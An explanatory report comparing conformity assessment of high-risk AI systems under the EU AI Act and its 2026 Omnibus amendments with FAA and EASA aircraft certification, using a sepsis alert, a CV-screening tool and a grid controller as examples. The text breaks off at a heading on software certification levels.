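# Conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems compared with aerospace certification

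## What conformity assessment and aircraft certification are

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. In aircraft certification, one of its most demanding forms, a public authority examines a new design and approves it before airlines may put the aircraft into service. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them, starting in December 2027. The Act classes systems as high-risk, and so subject to its strictest requirements short of a ban, either because of their use, such as sorting job applicants, or because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device.

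People who want AI assessed well often hold up aviation as the model, and its safety record makes it an attractive one. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a blog post from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), lists aerospace among the fields where safety concerns led to binding rules and where accidents are now extremely rare. This correlation alone doesn't show how much certification contributed, since better engines, pilot training and accident investigation have surely helped too.

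### Requirements and assessors

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. It defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, whether in a law, a standard or a technical specification. The requirement can be detailed (a cable must withstand 2,000 volts for one minute) or general (a machine must be safe to use). The assessor checks whether the requirement is met, and may find that it is not. The object assessed can be a product, a process, a set of data, a design, a person or a whole company. Assessment includes testing, which measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure, and inspection, which may rely on the inspector's professional judgement.

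A product can pass an assessment and still cause a harm that the requirements don't cover. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, ties conformity assessment to one list of requirements for high-risk systems, so a successful assessment shows that a system meets those requirements, not that buying it is a good idea.

It also matters who does the checking. In first-party assessment the organisation that supplies the product assesses it. Hiring a consultant does not change this: ISO/IEC still count the work as first-party if the consultant acts for the supplier and under its control. In third-party assessment the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. (Second-party assessment, by a buyer or user, exists as well but plays a small role in what follows.)

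A third-party assessor's independence has limits. A training presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that such an assessor has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment, since somebody pays for it. ISO/IEC group government regulators with the second parties, because they represent the public that uses the product, while NIST's *Learn the Basics* treats government as a fourth kind of assessor. How regulators are classified matters less than the fact that an aviation authority has the legal power to refuse certification and, unlike a private assessor, cannot lose a client to a more lenient competitor.

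### Approval before sale and enforcement after harm

A government can regulate a potentially dangerous product before or after it goes on sale. It can demand evidence of safety and keep the product off the market until that evidence is good enough, or it can let companies sell freely and respond with lawsuits, fines and recalls once something goes wrong.

Approval before sale can prevent the first injury, but it delays every product, including the good ones, and requires the assessor to know in advance what to look for. Enforcement after harm lets useful products out quickly and draws on what happened in actual use, but somebody has to get hurt first, and the victim has to notice and trace the cause. Victims fail to do this more often than one might think. Job applicants whom software has ranked near the bottom usually receive the same rejection as everyone else, so they have little reason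 to suspect the software. Everybody notices a regional blackout, but legal action afterward cannot undo the harm.

Real regimes combine assessment before sale with duties afterwards. Under the AI Act, the supplier must collect experience from use, and authorities can have a system withdrawn from the supply chain or recalled from the organisations already using it. Under aviation's "continuing airworthiness" rules, the certificate holder reports dangerous occurrences and proposes fixes for the authority to check. Few people in this debate want only one. They disagree about how much assessment should happen before sale and who should do it.

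### Two traditions

Under European product law, the manufacturer declares that its product complies and marks it with the CE mark. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) lists machinery, gas appliances, toys and drones among the categories that carry the mark. The procedures come from a 2008 legal template called the New Legislative Framework. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the template's eight procedures, or modules, lettered A to H. Each module sets out what the manufacturer must do and how far an outside body takes part, and riskier products get more demanding modules. The outside body is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. It is often a private company under contract to the manufacturer, an arrangement critics dislike, and a national accreditation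 authority supervises it. Manufacturers can also follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, and are then presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act's drafters built on this framework, partly so that products containing AI would not need a second, separate assessment. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring, the provider (the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name) carries out the assessment itself.

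In aviation, a public authority approves the design. Under the United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate, after finding that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations. A production certificate then covers the manufacture of copies, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Europe has a similar system under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the agency and the applicant agree on which rules apply to the design and how the applicant will demonstrate compliance with each before analysis and testing begin. Certification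 of a large airliner usually takes five to seven years. Even a variant of an existing aircraft can require extensive work. EASA's *From idea to the sky* reports that before the agency certified the Airbus A321XLR, a variant with a new kind of fuel tank in its fuselage, it held over 400 technical meetings with Airbus, and the file grew to more than 500 documents and 900 hours of test flights.

Aircraft makers do most of the work of certification themselves. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the applicant drafts the certification plans, supplies the engineering data and runs extensive ground and flight tests, while the agency agrees the plans, checks the findings and inspects prototypes. How closely EASA examines the applicant's evidence depends on the risk. US law also allows the FAA to certify competent companies and rely on their statements of compliance. The main difference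 from conformity assessment is who signs off at the end. Under the lightest European conformity assessment module, a manufacturer can start selling once it has signed its own declaration, whereas a new airliner cannot enter service until a public authority has approved it.

### How developers make a learned system

Conformity assessment and aircraft certification both developed around products whose makers could explain what each part was for. Much conventional software can be explained this way. For example, to warn a hospital that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a programmer could write a rule that sounds an alert if temperature exceeds 38°C and heart rate exceeds 90 beats per minute. Even if the rule is poor, a reviewer can read it, compare it with the requirement and work out what it will do for any patient.

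A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data and was not written out as rules. To build a sepsis alert this way, developers gather the records of many past patients, each with a label showing whether that patient went on to develop sepsis. These records are the training data. The developers then choose a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, of which there may be a dozen or many millions. A training program runs the function over the records, measures how far its outputs fall from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. Written out, it looks for parameter values θ that make the average

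(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where n is the number of patients, xᵢ is the record of patient i, yᵢ is what happened to that patient, f_θ(xᵢ) is the function's output, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the two. The function with its final parameters is the model.

A low average error on the training data doesn't show that a model will work on new patients. A model with enough parameters can overfit, which means it reproduces quirks of the training records and does badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some records out of training. They use some of these, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and adjust settings that training does not fit. They save others, called the test data or held-out test set, for an independent check at the end. The European Commission text of the AI Act defines training, validation and test data along these lines. The final check remains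 independent only if developers don't use the test set to improve the model.

Nobody wrote down what the alert should do for a 70-year-old with a mild fever and a falling platelet count. The developers chose the data, the form of the function and the penalty, and the behaviour followed from those choices. Often the whole reason for using this method is that clinicians can recognise many cases of sepsis without being able to state a rule that covers them. A statistician can still read a model with a dozen parameters and say roughly what it does, but when there are millions, nobody can in general match each one to a requirement, as a reviewer could with the temperature rule. Assessors therefore have to rely much more on tests and on evidence about how the developers worked.

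A test result holds for particular conditions. A system's operational domain is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as adult patients on general wards where nurses record vital signs every four hours. The AI Act does not have this term, but its "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use, is close in meaning. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. An alert designed for adults but used in a children's ward is both outside its operational domain and subject to distribution shift.

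Shift can also happen inside the domain. Suppose a hypothetical model for adults on general wards is right for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. If four fifths of the test patients are younger, it scores 92%. On the general wards of a hospital where four fifths of the adult patients are older, the same model would score 83%.

### Three systems, one question

The sepsis alert is one of three examples used throughout the comparison. It reads vital signs and laboratory results, and warns staff when its estimate of a patient's sepsis risk passes a threshold. It can miss a sick patient, or raise so many false alarms that nurses stop responding.

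The second is a CV-screening tool. An employer receives 3,000 applications for a job. The tool, trained on earlier applications and recruiters' decisions about them, scores each new one, and a recruiter reads only the top 200. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Bad scores don't kill anyone, but if past recruiters favoured one group over another, the training data contain that preference, and the tool may apply it to thousands of applicants without their ever finding out.

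The third example is a hypothetical electricity grid controller that decides when large batteries charge and discharge, and that was trained mostly on a simulated network. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and the controller's mistakes can spread through equipment that its developers neither built nor control. Its legal status depends on its role. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, software used only to optimise performance is not a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

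None of the three is much like an aircraft. The grid controller is the most similar, because it is a technical part of a larger machine and its failure causes physical damage. The CV-screening tool is the least similar. CDEI points out that safety is only one of the things AI assurance has to cover, and suggests that fairness and explainability might suit other kinds of certification. After interviewing experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields, it also found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because it depends on settled standards and methods.

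Aircraft certification has several parts, and AI regulation may be able to adopt some without the others. The dispute is over which parts can carry over to systems whose behaviour nobody specified in advance. An authority could agree the requirements for a sepsis alert with its developer beforehand without also making the final approval decision. The production certificate has no obvious counterpart, since copies of software are exact, although two hospitals that install the same alert may feed it quite different data. Incident reporting after approval looks easier to transfer. The European Union now requires its aviation rulemakers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account where an AI system serves as a safety component, so some borrowing already runs from AI regulation to aviation.

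## The European view: providers assess most high-risk AI themselves

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI, including the makers of CV-screening tools, decide for themselves whether their systems comply. The drafters chose this approach deliberately and for respectable reasons, although it looks lax compared with the certification of an airliner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the procedure in July 2026.

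### Two ways into the high-risk class

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk either because of product law or because of its use. The product route covers systems that are themselves regulated products, such as diagnostic software, and systems that work as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. These systems are high-risk if the law on the product requires a third-party assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws, including those on civil aviation, which are in a part that leaves aviation authorities their own procedures. The Omnibus narrowed this route slightly. If a product needs third-party assessment only because of, say, radio interference that harms nobody, that requirement no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

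Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Software that filters job applications is on the list. The grid controller is on it only if it serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. The sepsis alert would instead be classed as high-risk through medical device law. Some cases are still borderline. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in June 2026, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

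Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for unusual patterns in past human decisions, and preparatory tasks. A program that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but the CV-screening tool could not, because it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk.

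The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty. Niestadt (2026) reports in the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* that telecoms companies supported the idea, while data protection authorities, doctors and consumer groups opposed it. Legislators kept the duty and shortened the form. Keeping it was sensible because an authority can hardly review an exemption it doesn't know about.

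### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the 2026 amendments in the text. The requirements would apply to the sepsis alert roughly as follows.

The provider runs a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It also tests the alert against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. The data governance rules require the training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Records from a single university hospital, for example, would be a weak basis for an alert sold to small rural hospitals. The provider also has to look for bias in the data.

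Before sale, the provider must prepare technical documentation describing how it designed, trained and tested the system. The system must automatically log events during use, so that an investigator can later establish whether an alarm sounded. The provider must also give the hospital instructions covering how accurate the alert is and where it is known to fail. For human oversight, the design must let staff understand the alert's limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it. The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

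The Act sets no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy for a sepsis alert or a maximum gap in accuracy between younger and older patients. A harmonised standard could supply thresholds, or at least a way of choosing them. Until one does, a provider that assesses its own system both chooses the thresholds and judges whether the system meets them.

### Internal control and the notified-body route

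Internal control, the procedure that the provider carries out alone, takes up four short points in Annex VI. Stripped of cross-references, it has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures by which the company designs and tests products, manages data, monitors systems after sale and reports incidents.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
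3. It verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

At this stage, the provider reviews the record of the tests done during development. Annex VI does not require new ones.

Under Annex VII, a notified body carries out the assessment. The provider applies with the documentation for its quality system and for the AI system, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The notified body first audits the quality system. It then examines the technical documentation, with access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model, including the parameters, only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the training data are inadequate, the provider has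 to retrain the system before it applies again.

A successful provider receives a certificate that is valid for at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for an Annex I system. The notified body then carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

*Article 43* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) determines which procedure applies. Systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring and infrastructure, go through internal control. For biometric systems, the provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, for all the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their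 own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added.

| System | Ground for high-risk status | Procedure | Outside assessor | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Annex III, area 4 | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in infrastructure | Annex III, area 2 | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards fully applied | Annex III, area 1 | Annex VI or Annex VII | Provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
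| Biometric system, standards missing or partly applied | Annex III, area 1 | Annex VII | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs third-party assessment | Annex I | Medical device procedure plus parts of Annex VII | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Whatever the route, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the system's compliance. The provider must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, in digital form if there is no physical product to mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

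Providers also register most Annex III systems in the EU database before selling them. They register infrastructure systems nationally, and the public cannot see entries on policing and migration. The public entry for a hiring tool includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, so a rejected applicant who knows which tool the employer used can look up the accuracy its provider claims. The entry does not include the technical documentation, which describes the tests behind that claim.

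### A trial run on an emotion recogniser

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a complete self-assessment of one system, the facial emotion recogniser from an art installation called RIOT. A webcam captures a visitor's face, and the film on the screen changes with the emotion the software detects. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and classes other uses as high-risk under biometrics.

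The researchers rebuilt the software, which its developers no longer maintained. They assessed it using the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed reliability and fairness but ran out of time for other dimensions that they had judged just as risky.

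The first model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and got 53.88% of the validation images right. That is mediocre but well above guessing. Technical tests then turned up something that the accuracy figure had hidden: the model gave its answers a confidence of only about 27%, when an even split between four emotions would be 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its bets, tells the same story. For probabilities pᵢ the entropy is

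H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

which for four options has a maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The model scored 1.38. Some of this may be an artefact, because the penalty used in training depended only on the direction of the output and not on its size, so training had not fitted the numbers to serve as probabilities. Either way, a reviewer who read only the documentation would have missed it, and Annex VI consists largely of reading documentation.

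The team then enlarged the model from about 1,700 parameters to over 300,000, added a third collection of images, and used software to label each face by gender, race and age group. The new model got 68.19% of test images right, above the assessment's minimum of 60%. Its confidence rose to 78.7%, which Autischer and colleagues count as an improvement. But if that figure is an average over all its answers, the model is now overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points. The gain in accuracy is approximate, since the team tested the two models on different sets of images.

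On fairness, accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for white faces and about 62% for Black faces, a gap the team judged acceptable without explaining what gap would be too large. For people aged 70 and over, it was 45.61%. The researchers could not find more training images of older people and noted that this group was not the installation's main audience. The system still passed on fairness. This is defensible for an art installation, and the paper says other uses would require a fix first. But it shows how much discretion a self-assessor has, because the same team chose the dimensions and decided which failures counted.

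Autischer and colleagues make clear that this work did not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the procedure in the Act. The team had no quality management system under Article 17, did no monitoring after sale and signed no declaration. Even a more thorough team could not have used internal control under Article 43. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, and without harmonised standards for all the requirements, a provider of a biometric system has to go to a notified body.

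### The case for self-assessment

The provider knows things about its system that an outsider would struggle to find out, such as which hospitals' records went into the training data, which earlier versions failed, and which kinds of patient barely appear. The emotion recognition trial supports this point. In an earlier attempt, the researchers could only list the faults of the original software because they could not modify it. Once they had a version they could change, they could repair the faults they found, and they wrote much of the documentation as they worked. However, they had no product to sell, so their frankness about older faces is weak evidence of how a vendor would behave.

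There are also a great many systems to assess. EASA could examine a single Airbus variant so closely because new airliners are rare. Annex III covers software for schools, banks, employers and courts, and a small company can build such a product in months. If 5,000 systems needed assessment and each took three people two months (figures invented for illustration), the total would be 2,500 person-years of skilled work, not counting any work on updates.

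Those assessors mostly don't exist yet. Niestadt lists delays in designating assessment bodies among the bottlenecks that companies and authorities reported to the Commission. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies already designated under product laws such as the medical device rules assess AI in those products for 18 months, if they meet certain conditions. They have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Requiring these bodies to assess every hiring tool as well would probably lead to long waits or hurried assessments, and a hurried certificate may be worse than none because people trust it.

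Recital 125 of the Act gives a similar justification. It says certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks here are different, so outside assessment should stay limited "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) lets the Commission move hiring, infrastructure and the other Annex III uses to notified bodies later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether the bodies have the capacity. Meanwhile, authorities can demand a provider's documentation, and fines for breaking the main provider duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies face lower caps). How much this deters providers depends on the chance of getting caught, which is probably low for a hiring tool whose victims don't know it harmed them.

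The number of systems and the shortage of assessors seem to be stronger arguments for self-assessment than the provider's knowledge of its product. That knowledge is a good reason to have the provider do the work, but aircraft manufacturers also do most of the work of certification, and a public authority still makes the final decision. The main argument against requiring outside approval of every hiring tool is that there are too few people to do it. This argument supports self-assessment now but will weaken as assessors gain staff and experience. Whether assessors paid by the provider would catch more problems is a separate question.

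### What product procedures miss

Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but they write in their own names. Their main complaint is about AI inside regulated products, where the Act uses procedures from product laws that mostly predate it and were written to address other hazards.

AI in a product is classified as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment, and that law usually doesn't account for the risks AI might add. A product that was harmless enough not to need outside assessment can become more dangerous once a learned system controls a safety function, yet its legal class may stay the same. According to the Act's own recital 64, sectoral laws don't deal with risks specific to AI.

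The most striking gap Jacobs and colleagues found concerns custom-made medical devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to the highest risk class if a wrong decision could kill the patient. But device law exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment, except for implants in that class. Custom diagnostic software whose errors could be fatal therefore isn't high-risk under the AI Act, and the requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that legislators overlooked this gap, which the Omnibus did not close.

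They also object to the procedures themselves. Under one common combination, modules B and C, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and the manufacturer then makes sure that the copies match it. This suits a gas boiler, where the main worry after approval is a badly made unit. Copies of an AI system are identical, but its performance can decline as its users and data change, and nobody can fully predict a complex model's behaviour from one inspection. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessor also has to examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour and keep checking after approval. The original Act added neither check to the product procedures. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have added the audit of the quality system but created a new gap by removing the rules on examining the technical documentation.

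Their article came out a week before the final law, which addresses much of this objection. Article 43(3) now includes the audit of the quality system, the examination of the documentation and the continuing surveillance. Some product laws still let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if the standards it follows also cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

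The criticism still applies in full to internal control. Annex VI requires only one check of the quality system, with no follow-up, so the procedure criticised as inconclusive for opaque or changing systems is the normal one for hiring, education and infrastructure. The Omnibus also gives sectoral law a larger role elsewhere. It removes machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough for some of the AI Act's duties to no longer apply. How much protection remains will depend on the details of those rules.

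### Later dates and unfinished standards

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, it did so because the harmonised standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and keeping the original schedule would have raised companies' costs considerably.

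The Commission had proposed a start date some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around but which will take effect even if the standards are not ready. Niestadt reports an official estimate that the later timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, and the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay.

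The rules apply to a system already on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus's recitals, one lawful sale before that date is enough for the provider to keep selling the same model without an assessment. A vendor that sells its first CV-screening tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could therefore avoid the procedure indefinitely, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The loophole is limited because vendors usually want to retrain learned systems, but it still gives them a reason to leave old models unchanged.

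CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing the standards. A Council of the EU presentation shows their deadline slipping from April 2025 to August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a published standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

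By early December 2026 one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had got that far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard helps a provider show that it runs an orderly development process, as Article 17 requires, but does not create a presumption that any particular system is accurate, robust or fair.

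The standards on those requirements are not finished. The risk management standard was out for consultation as a draft in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, give forecast publication dates of January 2027 and May 2027. If the Commission's review takes about three months, as it did for EN 18286, both could be in place before December 2027. But the logging draft reached consultation more than 15 months behind schedule, and the current dates leave little room for further delay.

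CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure the two organisations adopted to save time. A draft that passes consultation can skip the final formal vote, and the comments it received then wait for the next edition. Providers get a standard sooner, but it is published with flaws that reviewers have already pointed out. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting more open. Openness matters more here than it would for gas boiler standards, because the people who write AI standards will help decide how large an error rate, or a gap between groups, a provider may accept.

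## How aircraft and their software are certified

Suppose a manufacturer wants to put automatic pitch trim on a new airliner. An airliner's balance shifts as it burns fuel and changes speed, and unless something keeps adjusting the tail, the pilot would have to push or pull on the control column for hours. On most designs, a motor turns a long screw that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. With automatic pitch trim, a computer controls the motor. On many airliners, the stabiliser can overpower the elevators, the hinged surfaces that the pilot moves with the column, so a motor that keeps running the wrong way can force the nose down until the pilot can no longer raise it.

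### Agreeing the rules and the evidence

The manufacturer applies to the aviation authority for a type certificate. The two sides then agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. For large aeroplanes, most of these come from part 25 of the US aviation regulations or its European counterpart, CS-25. The version in force on the day of application normally applies, so the requirements don't change during design, but an application for a large aeroplane expires after five years.

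If a design has a novel feature the rules don't cover, the authority writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that design alone. The FAA long handled new flight control technology this way. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that rewrote several requirements for aircraft systems, turned part of this practice into general law.

Two sections of part 25 matter most for trim. Section 25.671 requires that the aeroplane can still fly on and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls, or any combination of failures that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. Section 25.1309 covers nearly all systems and equipment, and requires more harmful failures to be less likely. The European version, in the group of rules that begins with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, is nearly the same. A manufacturer selling in both markets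 needs both approvals, and almost every organisation that commented on the FAA's draft rule asked for a text closer to the European one.

The next step is to agree on the means of compliance, which are the ways of showing that the design meets each rule. A calculation might show that the trim screw is strong enough, and a laboratory test might show that the computer withstands cold. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, sets out one acceptable way to comply with section 25.1309. Manufacturers may propose others, and the FAA advises them to get agreement early. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that when a technology is too new to have an accepted method, the FAA and the applicant work one out in an "issue paper" for that project. Internal control under the AI Act involves no such negotiation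 with a regulator.

### What could go wrong, and how badly

Engineers then carry out a functional hazard assessment early in the design. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly in each phase of flight. They put each answer, called a "failure condition", into one of five classes. The class determines how rare the condition has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
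|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
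| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The probability targets are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the target for a catastrophic failure condition, and it requires no calculation for minor ones.

If automatic trim switches itself off and warns the pilots, they trim by hand, which is probably a minor failure condition. If the stabiliser sticks, they have to fly and land with heavy controls, which might be major or worse. A trim runaway that nobody stops is catastrophic. Engineers also have to allow for a runaway being more dangerous just after take-off than at 35,000 feet, because the pilots have less height to recover.

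The classification depends partly on what the pilots would do, and the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of a crew error. Engineers therefore make a nearly yes-or-no judgement. If the pilots will recognise the problem and can deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis may treat their response as successful. The manufacturer must check this judgement with pilots and human factors specialists, and in complicated cases in a simulator. It is still a weak point in a calculation that may produce a probability as low as one in a billion. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of pilot response times, and the 2024 circular follows that instruction.

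Section 25.1309 requires that catastrophic conditions be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause them. The second requirement applies however reliable a part is, so a trim motor that depends on one highly reliable computer would not pass. The designer therefore adds a monitor, a second device that compares the stabiliser's actual movement with its intended movement and cuts the motor's power if the two disagree. The stabiliser can then run away unchecked only if the computer sends a false command and the monitor also fails.

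A dead monitor is hard to spot, because nothing happens until somebody needs it. The FAA calls this a latent failure. Suppose the monitor fails once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours (both figures are invented). The chance that it is dead at a given moment is then at most about

10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻³

If false commands come once in a million hours, the two failures coincide at a rate of roughly

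10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

which just meets the target. If false commands came ten times as often, mechanics would have to test the monitor every 100 hours. The interval becomes a certification maintenance requirement, which airlines flying the type have to follow.

Until 2024, the FAA concedes, US rules did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane with a hidden fault that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe, though manufacturers often scheduled inspections for such faults. The 2024 rule caps the probability of these hidden faults at 1 in 1,000 and requires the manufacturer to show that adding further protection is impractical. An FAA advisory group had recommended consistent rules on them in 2010, and Europe had adopted its version in January 2020.

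Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. A single event can disable both the computer and the monitor if they share a power supply or if one leak can soak them both. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

ARP4761A, the industry's handbook of safety assessment methods, explains how to look for such links. In a fault tree, engineers start from the runaway and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it. A failure modes and effects analysis goes in the opposite direction, from failures of individual parts up to their effects. Engineers also check the aeroplane zone by zone for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby.

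### Where one in a billion comes from

The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour looks like the product of careful measurement, but it comes from rough division. EASA gives the steps:

1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aeroplane's systems. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all such failures together.
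3. Nobody can check that total until engineers have analysed every system numerically. Regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share.

Put together:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

EASA's guidance calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. According to the FAA, the reasoning goes back to Concorde, for which the British aviation authority set the overall limit of 10⁻⁷ in the 1960s. The authority then found it onerous to add up every hazard, and later divided the limit by a hundred. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

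A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million flight hours. In that time, a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.075 times on average, which fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the whole life of the aircraft type. If 100 such conditions were all at the limit, they would cause 7.5 accidents on average. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit, since 7.5 accidents would be a very poor record for a modern airliner.

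The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals. It also won't accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It keeps the number because aircraft designed to it, along with the ban on catastrophic single failures and a good deal of engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

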